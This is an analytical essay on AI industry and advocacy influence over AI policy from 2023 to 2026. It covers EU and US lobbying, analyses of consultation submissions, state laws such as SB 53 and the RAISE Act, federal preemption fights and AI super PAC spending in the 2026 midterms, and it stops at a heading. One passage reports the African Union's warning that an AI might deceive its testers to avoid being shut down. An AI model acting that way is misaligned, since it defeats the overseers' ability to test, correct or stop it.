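Google had 302 meetings with senior Commission officials and members of the European Parliament between June 2024 and October 2026, more than any European company. The environmental groups WWF and Transport & Environment had 431 and 410, but largely failed to stop the EU from weakening its green laws. They mostly met Green and left-wing members, who are a minority in the Parliament, while American companies met members of every party. The counts cover all policy areas, not just AI, and the Financial Times treats them as estimates because it found errors in members' declarations. They still suggest that whom an organisation meets matters more than how often, which supports ControlAI's practice of briefing all parties.

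Corporate Europe Observatory argues that lobbying changed the AI Act. In March 2023, when leading members of the Parliament proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, lobbyists and others had 67 recorded meetings with members about AI. The Parliament then chose lighter duties for the models behind such systems. The timing is consistent with this claim, but right-wing members had objected to the proposal as soon as it appeared, and France, seeking to protect its own AI industry, later opposed strict rules. The final Act also kept binding duties for general-purpose models, although OpenAI and Microsoft had wanted the EU to regulate only how people use them.

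The group's better evidence is in documents it obtained from the Swedish government. During the final negotiations, Meta sent member states a 134-page table that set out the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's versions of the law, with Meta's wording in a fourth column. Microsoft asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts. These papers show the changes each company wanted, which a researcher can compare with the final law, whereas a meeting log would record at most a date and a company's name.

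Nvidia increased its US lobbying spending from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025, and had already spent slightly more than that in 2026 by September. Despite this spending, congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to attach the chip-tracking bill to the annual defence bill.

Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues looked beyond recorded lobbying in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests at the public's expense. They asked which outcomes would count as capture, which companies were trying to influence policy, and how. The experts worried mainly that the United States would end up with no AI regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others.

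The channels they named most often were:

- agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials consider (15 of 17 interviews)
- advocacy, including lobbying (13)
- academic capture, for example by funding researchers (10)
- information management, or controlling what officials get to know (9)
- cultural capture through status, when officials defer to prestigious people and firms (7)
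- media capture (7)

Lobbying registers cover only part of the second channel. The study collected the views of a small group of experts and did not measure influence. Agenda-setting was widely noticed, with 15 of the 17 experts mentioning it, but this doesn't show that it worked best. The interviews also predate the Trump administration's open partnership with the largest companies. Some of the channels are not unique to industry. For example, Politico's complaint about the congressional fellows paid by Open Philanthropy describes something close to agenda-setting by a foundation.

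AI companies defend their lobbying by arguing that officials need their knowledge. They train and test the models and see the failures first, so a regulator who never spoke to them would write rules that nobody could follow. Google also says that it has many meetings in Brussels because it has to deal with many new EU rules. Wei and colleagues accept that industry participation is important to policymaking. Much of OpenAI's recent lobbying in Washington concerned cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models, which few outsiders know as much about.

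Companies decide which knowledge to share. In the dispute over chip tracking, Nvidia reportedly admitted privately to something its trade association publicly doubted. Officials could judge the association's claim because IAPS had already published a workable method. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, with independent funding, so that officials can consult people outside the companies.

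## Consultation responses and citation patterns

An organisation's response to a public consultation records what it asked for, which meeting logs seldom do. Anyone may respond, including groups that no minister would agree to meet.

Companies make up a much smaller share of consultation responses than of officials' meetings. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of three countries, found that when Australia asked for views on AI, individuals sent 36% of the responses, firms 24%, universities and other research bodies 15%, and nonprofits 14%. The draft of the expert report behind SB 53 drew over 60 responses, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Part of the difference arises because Google's written response counts once, however many lobbyists it employs.

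### Counting words at the UN

The UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, after six months of consultations. It received 1,534 written submissions from governments, companies, organisations and individuals. Aneja and Gupta (2026) note in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group.

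CeSIA searched the submissions for particular words. Its head published the results in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, and a commenter then ran a different check.

| What the count looked for | Method | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cyber" | Word search | 518 | 34% |
| "red lines" | Word search | Over 200 | About 13% |
| Concern about loss of control or similar | AI model reading each text | 108 | 7% |
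| Biorisk | Word search | 32 | 2% |
| "superintelligence" | Word search | 15 | 1% |
| "artificial general intelligence" | Word search | 15 | 1% |
| Existential terms, such as extinction | AI-assisted rereading of 64 texts | About 9 | 0.6% |
| "takeover" | Word search | 1 | 0.1% |

CeSIA used exact string matching, counting each submission that contained a given sequence of letters. The method is quick and anyone can repeat it, but it can overcount or undercount. A search for "cyber" also finds "cyberbullying". A search for "superintelligence" misses "a superintelligent level", which DTx in Portugal used, and a search for "takeover" misses submissions that describe the same event in other words.

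The commenter who raised this last problem had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, look for the idea instead of the word. It found 108 submissions that raised loss of control, catastrophic misalignment or something similar. CeSIA's head replied that losing control of AI is not the same as extinction. CeSIA's own software had tagged 64 submissions as being about AI pursuing its own goals, but on rereading with another model, the head found only about nine that referred to extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. The essay now gives both figures. Both are inexact because they depend on a model's judgement, and some of the passages Claude picked out are mild.

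The 1,534 submissions came from governments, companies and individuals as well as NGOs, so the percentages do not support the essay's argument that almost no NGOs talk about existential risk. A low share was also to be expected, because even if all 45 organisations in the September 2025 headcount had written in about extinction, they would have made up less than 3% of the total.

The 108 is more surprising than the nine because it is well above the roughly 60 governance and advocacy entries on the AISafety.com map. Much of the concern must therefore have come from outside the AI safety community. The African Union warned that AI could itself be the "bad actor" and might deceive its testers to avoid being shut down. South Korea's government safety institute wrote that regulating some advanced risks after the fact may no longer be feasible.

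The UN's own reading of the submissions is quite different. Only governments put building capacity first, and most other groups ranked safety first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The two readings are compatible because the consultation's theme of safe and trustworthy AI was broad, and a group could put it first while thinking mainly of deepfakes or biased software. The most common request, made in more than 500 submissions, was for the Dialogue to continue after July.

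### Responses to the draft AI Act

Bakiner (2023) examined 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act to identify what respondents assumed about the subjects they raised, which a word count does not show. Bakiner uses the concept of a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared picture of what a technology is for and what kind of society it should help to create.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) report that respondents held conflicting views on what AI is and how it relates to society, politics and law; whether law can or should steer technical progress; and how far legislators should intervene in scientific and technical debates. Different types of stakeholder framed their concerns differently. Many also disagreed with the lawmakers about how AI's characteristics should affect the rules and what form legal oversight should take.

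Access Now called for a law based on rights instead of risks. It objected to the kind of law the EU was writing, and changes to a few clauses would not have met that objection.

### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain and received 10,068 comments in about five weeks. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) analysed the comments in *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper, and read 45 of them closely. Of these, 31 came from technology companies, venture capital firms and industry associations, three from other large companies, and 11 from universities, advocacy groups and think tanks.

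Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, classed every commenter as Big Tech, Small Tech or civil society, and gave every comment up to two of six worldviews, such as "Accelerationist", "Safety Advocate" and "Public Interest AI". It also discarded 485 comments that contained no usable policy view, including one that asked for data centres in Utah.

In the close reading, the clearest disagreement was over federal preemption of state laws, which Google, Meta and the venture capital firm True Ventures supported. Civil-society groups tended to welcome state experiments, and EFF pointed out that state legislatures had begun to address fairness. The two sides also differed on what should happen when AI harms someone. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights asked for regular, legally enforceable bias audits, while companies rarely mentioned discrimination. EFF wanted the public to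 have a say before government agencies buy AI systems. Microsoft and Amazon wanted the government to use more AI in defence.

Industry was also divided. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon stressed speed. Microsoft and IBM argued that customers would not adopt AI without trust, and supported voluntary standards. Venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation, and True Ventures called mandatory impact assessments a "gut punch to startups". Anthropic wanted the government to require tests if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks. It also asked for export restrictions on some model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Meta and IBM, by contrast, defended open release.

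These contrasts are more reliable than the totals for the full set, in which the model put 9,318 comments, 97% of those it kept, into "civil society". That category included individuals, governments, the media, trade associations and companies such as PepsiCo and JPMorgan Chase. It also included the US Chamber of Commerce, which was classed as an industry association in the close reading. A chart of civil society's worldviews based on the full set therefore mostly shows the views of members of the public.

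The researchers checked the sorting by comparing Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on a sample. The two agreed on about 99% of institution types and 85% of worldviews, but two models can make the same mistake. The researchers also instructed Gemini to class comments that stressed American leadership in a global race as "National Security Hawk". The White House had asked for views on maintaining American leadership, so commenters had good reason to use that language whatever their views.

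*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a later paper by Carvão and other colleagues, had six commercial models score five policy texts on how strongly each pursued five aims, including safety and national security. All six agreed on each text's main aim but disagreed widely on secondary aims. For the AI section of the US defence bill, the safety score ranged from 19 to 55. If the same is true of comments, the first worldview label in the 2025 study is probably reliable, and the second is much less so.

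Gemini assigned only one worldview to another 463 comments. Many of these commenters protested that training AI on copyrighted work is theft, and some wanted AI development to stop. Few directories or headcounts of AI governance organisations include the artists and writers who made these complaints.

The comments had a mixed effect on the plan. It adopted many commenters' call for closer cooperation between government and the private sector. It also went further than commenters had suggested in speeding up permits for data centres, partly by cutting environmental rules, according to *AI in every home*, an analysis by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

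### What commenters cite

Companies know more than anyone else about their own AI systems, so some scholars worry about "information capture", in which an industry gains control over a regulator's decisions by supplying large amounts of complex technical information. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US federal requests for views on AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, after testing it on documents they had annotated by hand. In that test, the model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on the type.

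For comments of equal length, civil-society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as companies did, and universities cited 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies, which suggests that companies leave legal arguments to their trade associations and rely on their own authority when they comment themselves.

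So companies do not seem to flood regulators with evidence through public comments. This is only modest reassurance, because they have other channels, such as the table of proposed wording that Meta sent to EU governments. A company can also describe its own systems without citing anybody, and a count of citations would miss this.

Tran and colleagues also counted how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study did so at least once, but 38 made 55% of all such citations, an average of about 55 each. The 38 were 13 civil-society groups, 10 companies, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Organisations that produce a lot of research can therefore present much of it to officials, whichever side they are on.

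About 42% of the research articles that commenters cited were preprints, which authors publish before peer review. The share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. When commenters cited their own research, the preprint share was 64% for companies, 49% for civil society and 39% for universities. The higher company figure is weak grounds for suspicion, because AI researchers everywhere publish preprints and the figure comes from only 117 citations.

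### Who writes with whom

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the research literatures on safety and ethics seldom engage with each other. *Mind the Gap!* found a similar divide in co-authorship. Across 6,442 papers from twelve major machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, over 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics.

The connections between the fields depend on very few people. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links, and removing a small number of the best-connected authors from the network made the separation much sharper. If a few of them changed jobs or subjects, the fields would lose much of their contact.

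The choice of conferences affects this result. Many ethics researchers publish in law and social science journals, and some safety researchers publish mainly on forums, so the study covers the technical part of both fields. The separation is more striking because collaboration should be easiest there.

Comparable evidence on organisations is thinner. Tran and colleagues cite research by Furnas and colleagues on congressional committees and think tanks of all kinds. Those aligned with different parties cited largely different scientific papers, and only 5% of the papers were cited by both sides. Tran and colleagues count existential-risk groups and rights groups together as civil society, so their figures cannot show whether the two cite each other.

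### Different dangers, similar rules

Organisations that write about different subjects can still ask for similar rules. Bristow and colleagues argue this about the safety and ethics camps, and the consultation texts partly support it.

More than 200 submissions to the UN called for red lines on AI. One came from the Global South Alliance, a coalition of rights groups, which wanted governments to agree which uses of AI are unacceptable because they threaten human rights, democracy or society's well-being. CeSIA, which supports the Global Call for AI Red Lines, wants limits that would also prevent loss of control. Both want bans, but a ban on mass surveillance would need different definitions, inspectors and tests from a ban on systems that escape human control.

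The American comments on testing follow the same pattern. The Leadership Conference wanted audits for bias, Anthropic wanted tests for national security risks, and the Center for AI Policy wanted independent evaluations of advanced AI. One law could require all three, and the groups would have little reason to oppose each other's requests. They might still compete over which tests the regulator funded first.

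In its *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum asked the UN to recognise "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate agreements that richer countries should do more. It also asked for protection of indigenous knowledge. Neither is a main demand of any leading existential-risk group.

The deepest disagreement is about who should decide. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one foundational text each from MIRI, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and DAIR. MIRI wants an international response to halt or strictly control AI development. Andreessen sees regulation as an obstacle to growth. DAIR wants marginalised communities to help design technology and to be able to refuse harmful systems. One text per camp is a small sample, and MIRI asks for much more than a group such as Encode. Still, a world authority that could stop a training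 run would distribute power differently from a community's right to refuse a product, even if both led to an AI system being switched off.

Disagreements between companies and everyone else are easier to see. CCIA, an American technology trade association, told the UN that industry should take part on an equal footing with governments. CFG, a European think tank, asked the UN to treat the concentration of computing power in a few companies as a governance problem rather than leave it to the market. Both existential-risk groups and rights groups could support CFG's request, though perhaps for different reasons.

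CeSIA's head hopes to unite advocates around a shared demand, as the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons did with its call for a ban. Red lines are a reasonable candidate because many groups already use the term. But an AI coalition would have to agree on a list of red lines, whereas the nuclear campaign had only one weapon to ban.

### What organisations leave out

CeSIA's head sees the rarity of existential language in the UN submissions as a sign of self-censorship. Some self-censorship certainly exists, as in the joint submission that named no risk and the red lines campaign's own FAQ, from which a detailed explanation of the dangers was removed. The head admits that the removal was a mistake. An organisation that asks for red lines may therefore worry about extinction without mentioning it.

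A text search cannot distinguish an organisation that hides this worry from one that does not have it. Some of the consultation's many submissions from Asia and Africa may also come from organisations that object to the subject itself. The policy analyst Dean Ball reported after the Delhi summit that people in global policy circles considered talk of very powerful AI impolite, because they heard it as an American imperialist idea. Researchers could learn more by comparing what the same organisation writes for a UN consultation, its donors and its own website.

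Form letters cause a different problem, because thousands of comments sent by a campaign's supporters may represent one organisation's view. Tran and colleagues removed near-identical comments, along with more than 10,000 attachments under two pages long, about 80% of which came from individuals. This made sense for a study of evidence, but it also removed much of what campaigns produce. Carvão and colleagues discarded only comments without usable policy content, so a well-organised campaign could have raised the share of its worldview in their results.

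Some consultation responses are never published in full. The working group behind California's report summarised the feedback on its draft without saying who had made which comments, as it had promised respondents. Researchers can see that the group changed the report, but they can link a change to an organisation only if that organisation published its own comments, as some did.

Consultation records also don't show which submissions persuaded officials. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 US federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially from well-funded groups, and Love argues that they did this to protect their rules against legal challenge. An organisation cited in a final rule may therefore have had its advice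 rejected.

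## Case studies of laws and the 2026 US elections

Following one law from first draft to final vote gives better evidence of influence than collecting submissions, because researchers can compare each version of the text with what each group asked for.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. It had no rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, which people can use for almost anything. Existential-risk groups and rights groups both wanted such rules. The Future of Life Institute lobbied for duties on the developers of these models, which it saw as a likely source of large-scale danger. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute made a similar demand in a brief backed by more than 50 researchers and organisations, arguing that developers would otherwise leave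 legal responsibility with the smaller firms that build products on their models.

Late in 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for general-purpose AI models instead of binding duties. OpenAI and Microsoft also opposed binding duties. The final EU AI Act kept them, at two levels. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 training operations, must also test them for dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents.

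The Digital Omnibus would leave most of these duties in place, but it would loosen the registration and privacy rules, postpone the rules for high-risk systems, and give companies more time to label AI-generated content. It would therefore mainly weaken rules that rights groups had fought for.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) compared the proposals article by article with the positions of Google, Microsoft, Meta and their associations, and found many of the industry's main arguments in the Commission's text. The comparison is useful, but the two groups were looking for matches, and a fuller test would also list what the companies asked for and did not get. Officials may already have agreed with some of the requests, since the Commission had its own reasons for wanting simpler rules.

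The package also changed whom the companies talked to. Meta met far-right members of the European Parliament once in the previous term and 38 times in the current one by January 2026. Far-right parties quickly supported the Commission's proposals. The Social Democrats called them unacceptable deregulation, and Malta asked for more time to study them. In the United States, by contrast, part of the populist right became one of the technology industry's most effective opponents.

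### California and New York

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. Early versions let the attorney general sue before a model had done any harm. Anthropic asked the legislature to remove that power and, after it largely did so, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress still opposed it. Newsom objected that a threshold based on size would miss smaller dangerous models and ignore how people used the large ones.

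The successor, SB 53, dropped the shutdown duty and the liability for catastrophes but kept the duties to publish and report. New York's RAISE Act, which state assemblyman Alex Bores sponsored, is similar. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating the fines down to $1 million and $3 million and bringing the text closer to California's. New York still requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

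| Fight | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Economic Security California Action, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA | OpenAI, Google, Meta, trade associations | Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action, Oakland Privacy, the state labor federation, Anthropic | Chamber of Progress; TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce unless amended | Newsom signed a weakened version |
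| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | AI safety groups, Anthropic | Technology investors | Hochul signed a weakened version |
| Ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Trump administration, large technology companies | Rights groups, AI safety groups, state officials of both parties, some Republican senators | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Three-year federal freeze, 2026 | Its House sponsors; trade associations want a single national standard | Unions, consumer advocates, 203 state lawmakers, EPIC | A narrower bill replaced the draft |

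In both states the maximum fine fell by 90% before the governor signed the law, which left companies with penalties too small to matter much to a firm with billions in revenue. The existential-risk groups that campaigned for the two laws got requirements for public safety plans and incident reports. Unions and privacy groups also supported the California bill, but neither bill contained much of what such groups usually ask for, such as bias audits or limits on police surveillance. Think tanks mostly worked earlier, on the expert report that shaped SB 53.

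### Federal preemption

Technology companies and the Trump administration responded to state laws by trying to override them, starting with the ten-year moratorium proposed in the 2025 budget bill. The industry argues that 50 sets of rules slow companies down. CCIA, the technology trade association, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure that depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

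Opponents of the moratorium had different reasons. Rights groups wanted to keep state laws on privacy and discrimination, child-safety groups wanted rules for chatbots, and existential-risk groups wanted states to be free to pass bills like SB 53. Forty state attorneys general from both parties also objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against AI copies of singers' voices.

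The Senate rejected the moratorium by a wide margin, but negotiations had nearly produced a narrower one, and the vote might have been close. At the end of June, Blackburn agreed with Senator Ted Cruz on a shorter, five-year moratorium with exceptions for child safety and for performers. Child-safety advocates and populist conservatives attacked the compromise, and she abandoned it a day later. Support then collapsed.

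A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in December 2025. President Trump then signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, said a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. EPIC has also opposed each later step, including a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act conflicts with federal rules (Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)).

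The administration has changed state law without winning any of these arguments in court. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. Utah Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like SB 53, with a child-protection plan for chatbots, which cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House told the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Fiefia won a state Senate seat in June by unseating a fellow Republican with 69.5% of the primary vote. Connecticut's governor, a Democrat, ignored CCIA's request for a veto and signed a broad AI law.

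In June 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a 269-page draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. It satisfied few outside groups. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats did so within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one AI safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the freeze to challenge other state measures in court.

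The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would stop states from adding duties for AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors or the states' own purchasing. The three areas are the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which the coalition's existential-risk groups campaigned for, while the exceptions cover much of what its rights groups care about. Rights groups could therefore accept the bill more easily than existential-risk groups could, unless its federal duties were stronger than the state duties it replaced.

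On 19 November, after the Democrats had won the House, Trahan proposed turning the clause into a "floor", so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. A floor would suit both groups but would give CCIA little of the uniformity it wants. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia and Butler both argued for keeping strong state protections, but they differed on what Congress should do. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep fraud, deepfakes and child safety for the states, although his own bill dealt with catastrophic risk. Butler said Congress should match the strongest state laws (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

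The coalition against preemption has been the widest in AI governance, probably because its members can oppose preemption without agreeing on what a federal law should contain.

### How much a bill's history proves

These cases show who took a public position, what they asked for and what the final text contains. Sometimes they also give evidence of what caused the outcome. That evidence is fairly good where one actor made a specific request and the text changed soon afterwards, as with Anthropic and the attorney general's powers in SB 1047. The Utah case is similar, though Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew the bill, so it is unclear how much of the pressure came from the White House and how much from his colleagues.

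Dividing credit within a winning coalition is much harder. LawAI (in its memos), the attorneys general, child-safety groups and conservative broadcasters all opposed the moratorium, and each can claim to have helped defeat it. The moratorium might still have failed if any one of them had not taken part. Organisations with good communications staff will tend to get more credit than they earned.

The choice of cases also makes existential-risk groups look more important than they would in a random sample of the AI laws that states passed in 2025. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures that year, and 131 became law. The few that get national attention are those with frontier AI companies on one side and organised critics on the other. These case studies would miss a think tank that quietly improved a bill on AI in hospitals, or a company that persuaded a committee chair not to schedule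 a hearing.

### Four networks in the midterms

Preemption was also a motive for much of the AI money spent on the November 2026 elections. The industry's political groups wanted a single national framework and sought to defeat lawmakers who favoured tougher rules (Stan 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

| Network | Main donors | Aim | General-election result |
|---|---|---|---|
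| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Light federal rules that override state laws | Won in safe seats, lost its three most competitive races |
| Public First | Anthropic (for education and policy only), Dario Amodei, AI researchers | Binding safeguards, and no freeze on state laws without adequate federal ones | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
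| Guardrails Alliance | AI company employees, teachers' unions | Making AI industry money a liability for candidates | All five targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic Party donors | Attacking Republicans over AI | All six targets lost |

Leading the Future began in August 2025 and copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent heavily in 2024 to defeat sceptics and reward supporters in both parties. It has a Democratic arm, Think Big, a Republican arm, American Mission, and a newer super PAC that supports data centres. Public First, founded a few months later by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, also has an arm for each party. The attempted moratorium had brought together consumer advocates, antitrust groups, technology policy veterans and engineers who had grown rich from AI and feared it, according to ynet's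 *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli summary of a Politico investigation.

The two smaller networks, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, are openly hostile to the industry. The Democratic strategists Rob Flaherty and Karthik Ganapathy run Tomorrow Together. Guardrails Alliance targets candidates that Leading the Future supports, including Democrats. Most rights groups stayed out of the elections because US charities may not campaign for or against candidates.

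### Money raised and money spent

By 6 November, AI-focused super PACs had spent $27.9 million on the industry side and $44.4 million on the other, according to Gage. The totals come from a tracker by the newsletter Transformer, which uses reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the US campaign finance regulator (Transformer's *About This Tracker*). They count independent expenditures, which are mostly advertisements for or against a candidate for Congress. They exclude spending on staff, general advertising about AI and races for state office, including the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Florida's new governor, Byron Donalds.

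The industry figure looks a little low. In mid-October, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) put the network's spending at $28.4 million, and the network made its largest general-election bet after that. The difference might be that only one of the figures includes state races.

Groups announce much more money than their committees report receiving. Leading the Future said in April that its network had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)), but FEC records show that its main committee had received about $76 million by 14 October, including $25 million each from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans. Part of the difference is money that donors had promised but not paid. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested,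 and the investor Ron Conway said he would not give again. The committee reported no new donations in the third quarter.

Transfers can inflate spending in the same way. Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028* notes that $47 million of the $52 million that left the main committee by mid-October went to other committees. Adding a transfer to the cost of the advertisement it later paid for counts the money twice. This may be why NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million.

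Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action, said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)), and the group says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms. The $63 million is more than the tracker's total for the whole side, so it must include spending that the FEC reports do not list as independent expenditures.

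### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) therefore counts it among the "Big AI" donors, who together gave more than $180 million to super PACs and groups that do not disclose their donors. In this view, both sides of the contest represent companies trying to choose their own regulators. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pigman (2026), in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*). A conservative newspaper extended the charge to supposedly independent groups that warn about AI (Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*).

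The company's main reply is that it restricted both gifts to public education and policy, and that Public First Action may not use them to influence any candidate's election (Anthropic (2026)). It had not made this clear in February, when Reuters and others reported that the money would back candidates. The restriction became public in April, after Transformer, in *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, asked whether the gift broke a law against political contributions by government contractors. Transformer noted that the misunderstanding had probably helped Public First by making it look like a stronger rival to Leading the Future than it was.

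If the restriction held, none of Anthropic's $40 million is in the $44.4 million spent on elections. Even so, the restricted money can allow more election spending. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may campaign as long as this is not its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean less than half its spending. Each dollar it spends on education therefore allows it to spend almost another dollar of other donors' money on candidates. It also ran an advertisement that praised Representative Josh Gottheimer and asked voters to call him about AI safeguards, and tax rules may count this advertisement as education.

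Other election money came from people whose wealth depends on the AI industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a Public First super PAC (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). An allied committee, Dream NYC, got most of its money from an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee.

Critics also say that Anthropic wants rules that would hold back competitors, which the company denies (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026)). The laws it has supported fit this charge poorly, because SB 53 puts its full duties only on the largest companies, including Anthropic, and largely exempts small rivals. Anthropic also wants governments to be able to block the release of dangerous models, including its own. Its support for tighter chip export controls fits the charge better, since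 those would hurt Chinese competitors. Public First is partly company-funded, as the critics say, but it asks for rules that would constrain Anthropic, its largest known donor.

### One primary in Manhattan

The two sides opposed each other in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores was a candidate. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Its early advertisements attacked laws like his RAISE Act as a "chaotic patchwork" (WYSU (2026)), and later ones stressed that the convicted cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried had once funded a committee supporting Bores. Public First and its allies spent between $15 million and $19 million for him, depending on which committees one counts. About $27 million went into the race, more than a third of what AI super PACs spent in the election cycle.

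Bores lost narrowly to Micah Lasher, who told both companies in his victory speech that they would not influence his votes (Fortune (2026)). Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). Carson of Public First called the result a tactical defeat and a strategic victory, because other politicians had seen that the industry's critics could raise money too (Encode AI).

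Calvin's explanation is possible, but advertising is a simpler one. Bores's supporters outspent his opponents by about two to one, and a little-known candidate usually rises in the polls after more than $15 million of favourable advertising. The margin was small, so industry money may have led to Bores's defeat, but it did not produce a friendlier member of Congress. Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

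The primary also affected the general election. Leading the Future's opponents had shown they could match it, its donors were under pressure, and AI was becoming unpopular. By late October, only 5% of the two large networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

### Results in a Democratic wave

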